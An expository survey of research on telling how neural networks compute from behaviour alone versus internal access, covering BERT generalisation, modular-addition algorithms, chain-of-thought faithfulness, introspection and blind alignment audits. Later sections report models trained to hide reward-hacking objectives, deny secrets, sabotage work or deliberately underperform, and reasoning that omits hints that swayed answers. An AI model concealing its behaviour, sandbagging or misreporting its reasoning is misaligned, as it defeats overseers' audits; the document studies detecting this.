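In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the MNLI entailment data. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples, with only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples varying.

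On new questions of the same kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 questions, all the copies got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

The copies differed much more on HANS, whose sentence pairs detect models that infer entailment from shared words. In the pairs below, the first sentence does not entail the second, and random guessing would score 50%.

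| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A copy that scores 0% on the first kind of pair behaves as if word order doesn't matter, while one that scores 66% must be using word order at least some of the time. An outsider with only the MNLI results would have no reason to suspect this difference. Agreement on ordinary questions is weak evidence of a shared mechanism when different mechanisms would give the same answers to those questions.

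### Two ways to add on a clock

Two networks can also compute differently even when both are right on every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 59, just as hours wrap around at 12, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a clock. They found two different algorithms in these networks.

Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle, 30° apart. Measured from 12, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

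The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1. Since the network stores coordinates rather than angles, it has to use a trigonometric identity:

$$\cos(300°+90°)=\cos300°\cos90°-\sin300°\sin90°=0.5\times0+0.87\times1=0.87$$

This is the cosine of 30°, as it should be. The calculation multiplies the two inputs together, which the attention mechanism can do.

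The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The network doesn't need to multiply the inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, and ReLU layers can easily compute absolute values.

The midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the clock is the centre, which has no direction. This weakness appears in the scores that the algorithms give to each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b*:

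$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(30°(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\big|\cos\big(15°(a-b)\big)\big|\,\cos\big(30°(a+b-c)\big)$$

| Sum | Right answer | Clock: right answer | Clock: next best | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained networks avoided the problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers on opposite sides of one circle were closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with six it got every sum right.

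A complete Pizza network and a Clock network both answer every sum correctly, so they can't be told apart by their answers. Zhong and colleagues used two other measurements. For one, they slightly changed each input's position and compared the effects on the output. A Pizza network uses the midpoint of the two inputs, which treats both alike, so the two effects should match. Their similarity was 99.37% in one network and 33.36% in the other. This measurement requires access to the network's internals.

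The second measurement requires only the logits. In a Pizza network, the right answer's logit depends on how far apart the two numbers are. One index of this dependence is near 0 when distance matters a lot and near 1 when it hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. For the two sums in the table that equal 1, the right answer's lead over the next best is 0.13 both times under Clock, but falls from 0.13 to 0.03 under Pizza. Log-probabilities from an API could in principle reveal the same pattern, because they preserve the differences between logits, but text alone would not.

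Stronger attention made a network more likely to learn Clock, and wider layers made it more likely to learn Pizza. But only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, so an investigator who assumed that every network used one of these two algorithms would often have been wrong. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other solutions for future study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. In both, a neuron may respond to evenly spaced numbers, such as roughly every fourth one. Such a neuron leaves several possible answers, and combining neurons with different spacings narrows them to one. The paper compares this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to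 11. Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

A network may also have abilities that never appear in its output. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count how often a requested letter (a, b or c) appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the networks to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

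Networks that had rarely practised counting b during pretraining did well only on strings with this pattern. This suggested they were using the shortcut, which would give 3 for a string with two a's and five b's. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed that fine-tuning had kept the old ability to count a's and added a small change on top, which they called a wrapper.

The researchers then found that a simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the activity in the network's intermediate layers. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons largely restored the network's ability to report the number. Less gentle fine-tuning on the shortcut data removed some of the information, so an ability that disappears from the output may be hidden or partly lost.

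Jain and colleagues found similar results in small models that write children's stories. Two of these models included a plot twist in only 12% of their stories. One had learned to write twists before the researchers trained it not to, and the other had never trained on stories with twists. The researchers then trained both to write twists.

| Steps of new training | Model that had learned twists earlier | Model that had not |
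|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The models' initial rates of writing twists were too similar to tell them apart. The first model's faster recovery shows that it had kept some of what it had learned. Customers of a closed model likewise can't tell from a refusal or failure alone whether training removed an ability or hid it. The models in these experiments were far too small to show how often commercial training hides an ability rather than removing it.

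### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

If a model's answers do not reveal its method, a user can ask the model to explain how it got them. One experiment in a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals compared the model's explanation of how it did a sum with the computation in its network.

The researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of Haiku. Its units, called features, tend to respond to recognisable patterns, such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers then traced which features contributed to Haiku's answer to 36 + 59.

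They found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95.

When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the trace showed no such procedure. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add through a separate process.

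To check that Haiku used the last-digit feature, the researchers found a case where it was active in an academic citation. Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal, counting from 1959, and correctly gave 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", Haiku predicted 1998.

The trace captures only part of the computation, and the researchers chose to publish cases where their method worked well, so Haiku might have done some carrying that they missed. But its explanation left out the estimate, which was an important part of what they found.

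In that experiment, Haiku explained the sum after answering it. When a model writes its reasoning first, each step becomes input for the next, so the text can be part of the computation, but it can still be misleading. In another experiment, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said the result was 4. Haiku cannot calculate this cosine directly, but wrote that it was 0.8. The trace showed it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5.

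The researchers then changed the user's suggested answer, and Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. When they changed the suggested answer for a square root that Haiku could calculate, Haiku still gave the right answer. Anyone with API access can run this kind of test.

### How often models mention a hint

Researchers have run similar tests on a large scale, asking a model each multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. They call reasoning unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

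*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 did so only 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where the answer switched to the hinted option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

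| Hint | Share acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's second scoring method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. It gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. A model may mention the professor but then argue for the answer on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not.

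DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main results, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous, or the served model had changed. A rate from one such study is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general.

The difference between the hidden reasoning and the final answer matters more for closed models. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Customers of OpenAI's closed reasoning models receive the reasoning encrypted, so they cannot read the text most likely to acknowledge the hint.

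Reasoning training seems to help models report what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested seven kinds of cue and found that reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. They caution that the tasks were artificial and that mentioning a cue is only one aspect of faithfulness.

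*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in prompts without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, it may say "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the model may have been inclined to say "yes" before it wrote either. In the study, reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful. The same test works on a closed model that gives its arguments in the answer.

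### Reports of injected states

The hint tests compare a model's account with something in the prompt. In introspection experiments, researchers change the network's internal activity and see whether the model can report the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method called concept injection, in which researchers add an activity pattern associated with a concept while the model is running, then ask the model about its internal state. If the model's reports change with the injected concept, its internal state must have influenced them.

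An injected concept could make related words more likely, so that a model seems to report it by accident. *Latent Introspection* (2026) guards against this by injecting the concept only while the model processes the first part of a conversation, then asking about the injection after it has stopped. The text is identical with and without the injection, so the model can detect it only from what remains of its earlier internal activity. Concepts produced an average effect of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for random noise of the same strength.

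*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires an introspective report to be correct and to depend on the internal state it describes. The model must not infer that state from text it has already written, and the report must come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of it into words. The study identified components of the model that affected whether it reported an intervention and where in the text it located the intervention. This supports the view that some models can report on their own processing in a limited sense.

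The newest result is largely negative. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it in the network where the answer formed. They could also train the model to name the state without error. But without such training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports than the control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

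A model may therefore be able to report some internal states but not others, even when the others affect what it does. All four studies needed access to the network's activity, both to create a state and to know which report would be correct. A customer who asks GPT-6 Astra how it reached an answer lacks that access, and can't tell from the studies' positive results whether that particular explanation is accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also acknowledges that injection puts models in an unnatural situation, so it is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary conversations.

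### What behaviour can rule out

Behavioural evidence is better at ruling out mechanisms than at identifying them. If a mechanism predicts one answer and the model reliably gives another, the model must be doing something else. For example, a BERT copy that gets 66% of the swapped sentences right cannot be relying on shared words alone, and a model that solves new addition problems cannot be relying only on a lookup table of realistic size.

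Cognitive psychologists face a similar problem, because they usually cannot observe a person's reasoning directly. Systematic errors are especially useful to them. A child who writes 52 − 17 = 45 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The correct answer, 35, would reveal much less about the child's method, since every correct method gives it.

Errors could also help distinguish the two accounts of how Haiku adds. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85 instead of 95. A model that combines the right last digit with a poor estimate could get either 85 or 105. If a model's wrong answers to harder sums were often 10 too high, forgotten carries would not explain them.

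Psychologists also use response times. In 1966, Saul Sternberg asked people to remember a few digits and then say whether another digit was among them. Each additional digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list one digit at a time, because if they stopped at a match, the time for "yes" answers would rise more slowly. James Townsend later showed that some processes that check all the digits at once could produce the same times.

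Response time is less informative for language models, because an ordinary transformer uses about the same amount of computation for each token whether the question is easy or hard. The number of reasoning tokens is a better measure, and it differed between o1-preview's two acronym tasks when accuracy did not.

Researchers can sometimes confirm an explanation based on behaviour by examining the network itself. Jain and colleagues inferred the shortcut in their counting networks from errors on unusual strings, and then found the count of a's inside the networks. The evidence for BERT is less detailed. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and colleagues that divided the 100 copies into those that did relatively well on the overlap sentences in HANS and those that failed badly. Nearly the same division appeared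 in their weights. Copies from the same group could be joined by a path of intermediate weights along which performance stayed good, while a region of poor performance separated copies from different groups. The difference in behaviour therefore corresponded to a difference inside the networks, although this does not show what steps either group used.

### When the weights leave several explanations

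Even full access to a network may not narrow the possible explanations of how it works to one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simple logical steps can compute XOR in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

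The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every part of it. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could perform the whole task alone. They found 85 circuits, and on average each could be validly interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They counted a match only if changing the neurons had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Even interventions inside the network, which are stronger evidence than its answers, did not determine which algorithm it used.

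The problem got worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It is unclear whether this happens in large language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit, and training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

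They do not think every explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to change a network's behaviour can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of the change. But a researcher who claims that a closed model uses the same algorithm as an open one first has to establish which algorithm the open model uses, and several algorithms may fit the open model equally well.

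## Blind audits with and without access to weights

An investigator may only need to know whether a model has a hidden trait, such as a bias or a habit of underperforming on tests, and not what algorithm it uses. Researchers can run a blind audit to measure how much access to the weights helps in finding such a trait. One team trains a trait into a model, auditors try to find it without being told what it is, and the first team then reveals the answer. The organisers decide what each auditor can see, so they can compare results from text alone with results from the weights. Queries cannot find a trait that a developer has hidden with cryptography, but the traits in these audits are much cruder.

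### From human teams to agents

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game with four human teams in 2025. Their model had a reward-hacking objective (it exploited flaws in how training scores answers), and they had also trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

Four teams are too few for a reliable comparison, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the audit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can repeat the same audit any number of times. The agent could chat with the model, examine the model's internal features and search its training data. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents. In one run, the agent saw signs in the internal features that the model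 recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with the model.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search, which customers of a closed model don't have, were key to winning. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 versions of the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and half from documents that described it. Each model then received either weaker or stronger training not to admit the behaviour when asked.

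The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Possible through a chat API? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | Supplies 50 conversations that another auditing program had with the model | Yes | 30.9% |
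| Automated prefilling | Writes many different openings for the model's answers | Only if the API lets users start the answer | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | Has the model write the user's side of a conversation | No | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | Has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest | No | 22.3% |

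The best three tools work with text alone. Without automation they did no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from having a second model write many varied prompts. But the best two do not work through a chat API, because the API adds its own turn markers to the input. A customer of a closed model would therefore get a result closer to the 35.5% than to the 58.0%.

Tools that read or alter internal activity helped on some models and hurt on others. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker denial training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger denial training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Across all 56 models, these gains and losses nearly cancel out. Honesty steering caused much of the loss, and the other four internal tools averaged roughly 3 points above ordinary chat.

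How much each tool helped depended on the behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that lists the model's active internal features raised this to 8, and one that describes internal activity in words raised it to 14. Two text-only tools reached 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour. Automated user sampling found it in at least 14 of 16 runs, because the model kept writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

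These rates depend partly on the agent's skill. In one case, the model cheated on coding tests, and its internal features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. Despite this clue, the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A better investigator might learn more from the same internal tools.

### Secrets and hidden rules

Two other benchmarks help explain when auditors can rely on text alone. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a word in a guessing game, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling uncovered it more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Internal tools helped less. A model can refuse a direct question without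 using the secret, in which case internal tools have little to detect.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled how much the models revealed about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict 90 more.

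When a model had learned to explain its true rule, an auditor who read its explanations did at least as well as one with any internal tool. When a model gave a false explanation or none, the best internal tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools use gradients, which measure how much the decision would shift if the representation of each fact changed slightly. Several other well-known internal tools gave no reliable benefit.

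Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

$$\text{gain in accuracy}\le\sqrt{I/2}$$

Here *I* is the information the tool's output adds about the model's decision when the auditor already has the text. If *I* is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the text already contains everything the tool would reveal, *I* is zero and so is the gain.

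The auditors in this benchmark saw ten random cases and could not choose their own. An API customer could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision flips, as in an invariance test. This should provide much of the information that the gradients did, but it would take more queries.

### Overt sabotage and deliberate underperformance

Text-based audits can work well on a model that does not hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, but the agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the clearest examples got lost among thousands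 of conversations. Outsiders would find such an audit harder to run, because the auditor was looking for one known kind of misconduct and some of the evidence was in the models' reasoning, which customers of closed models often cannot read in full.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave auditors a harder task. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The auditors first spent 160 person-hours examining the models through prompts, transcripts and readings of internal activity. They classified one model correctly, but missed one of the underperformers and wrongly labelled all three benign models as underperformers.

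In a second phase, the organisers let the auditors train the models, and the total rose to two out of five, still below the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Training was nevertheless the most useful form of access, since a single worked example from the relevant test restored full performance in every underperforming model. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, which made them look like underperforming models. Training is therefore better for removing this kind of underperformance than for proving that it was there.

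### The argument for deeper access

In January 2024, before any of these games, Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than API access. They distinguished five kinds of access.

| Access | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see limited internal information, such as token probabilities |
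| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model, including fine-tuning, without being able to copy the weights |
| White-box | Inspect, change and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Read the developer's code, documentation, training data and internal test results |

Casper and colleagues gave reasons why black-box access is inadequate for audits. Auditors can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they can miss rare failures. Auditors also cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Explanations based on outputs alone are often unreliable.

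The later games support some parts of this argument better than others. Being able to train the model helped in the sandbagging game, and access to the training data helped Anthropic's agent. The case for reading internal activity is weaker, because good prompting matched or beat it in most comparisons.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system being audited, works for any architecture, and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. It also shows how the system would behave in practice, whereas an auditor with only the weights would miss the rest of the served system. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access, so it is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say.

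The main drawback of sharing weights is that they could leak, and no one can undo a leak. Casper and colleagues propose reducing this risk with secure research rooms, legal agreements and de facto white-box access, which lets auditors run experiments on the developer's own machines without taking a copy of the weights. De facto access would have been enough for every internal tool in these benchmarks, since none requires the auditor to have a copy. The risk of a leak is therefore a strong objection to handing over the weights but a much weaker one to de facto access.

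### What evaluators could see

Outside evaluators long had little more access to models than ordinary customers did. Casper and colleagues wrote that voluntary audits of leading closed models had mostly relied on inputs and outputs. In October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues said that external auditors generally still had only black-box access to models before release.

Access grew in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, use their most capable internal models for an exercise covered in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could read the models' raw reasoning and received non-public information about their capabilities and how the companies used and monitored them.

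In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of this information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but questioned the company's judgement about its early warning threshold, thinking it plausible that those models had already crossed it. An evaluator with only API access would have had little basis for questioning this judgement, since much of the evidence concerned work inside the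 company.

The public cannot check most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that it removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, whereas anyone with an account could repeat an API-only test.

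### Planted and natural traits

All the success rates above come from planted traits, which may be easier or harder to find than traits that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal activity before and after training planted a trait. The difference revealed the subject of the training even when the models were reading unrelated web text. An agent with this information identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to the narrow training data. Mixing unrelated text into that data removed most of them.

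Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem. In an earlier draft, they trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated conversations, and tools that examine a model's internals were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They added such conversations for the final version.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same traits by seven different methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed them about equally often. ("Model organism" usually means a model with a planted trait.) One internal tool identified the trait 41.1% of the time in these models. The rate fell to 16.3% when new models learned the traits only from the first models' outputs, and to 10.8% when the researchers worked the trait into a model's original post-training, which is closer to how a natural trait might arise. Mixing in unrelated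 data had no consistent effect, contrary to what Minder and colleagues had found.

Planting a trait can also damage a model in ways that make text-based audits harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. One model gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, which made the audit less successful. Internal tools may therefore have had an advantage in that benchmark partly because some models had become less able to explain themselves. Less damaged models were also easier to read with one common internal tool, so a trait is not always harder to find in a more realistic model.

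The sandbagging game has a similar uncertainty. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, which may make the underperformance harder to detect than underperformance that results from a model's reasoning. But they warn that one worked example may not be enough to restore the performance of a model that underperforms because of goals it developed in training.
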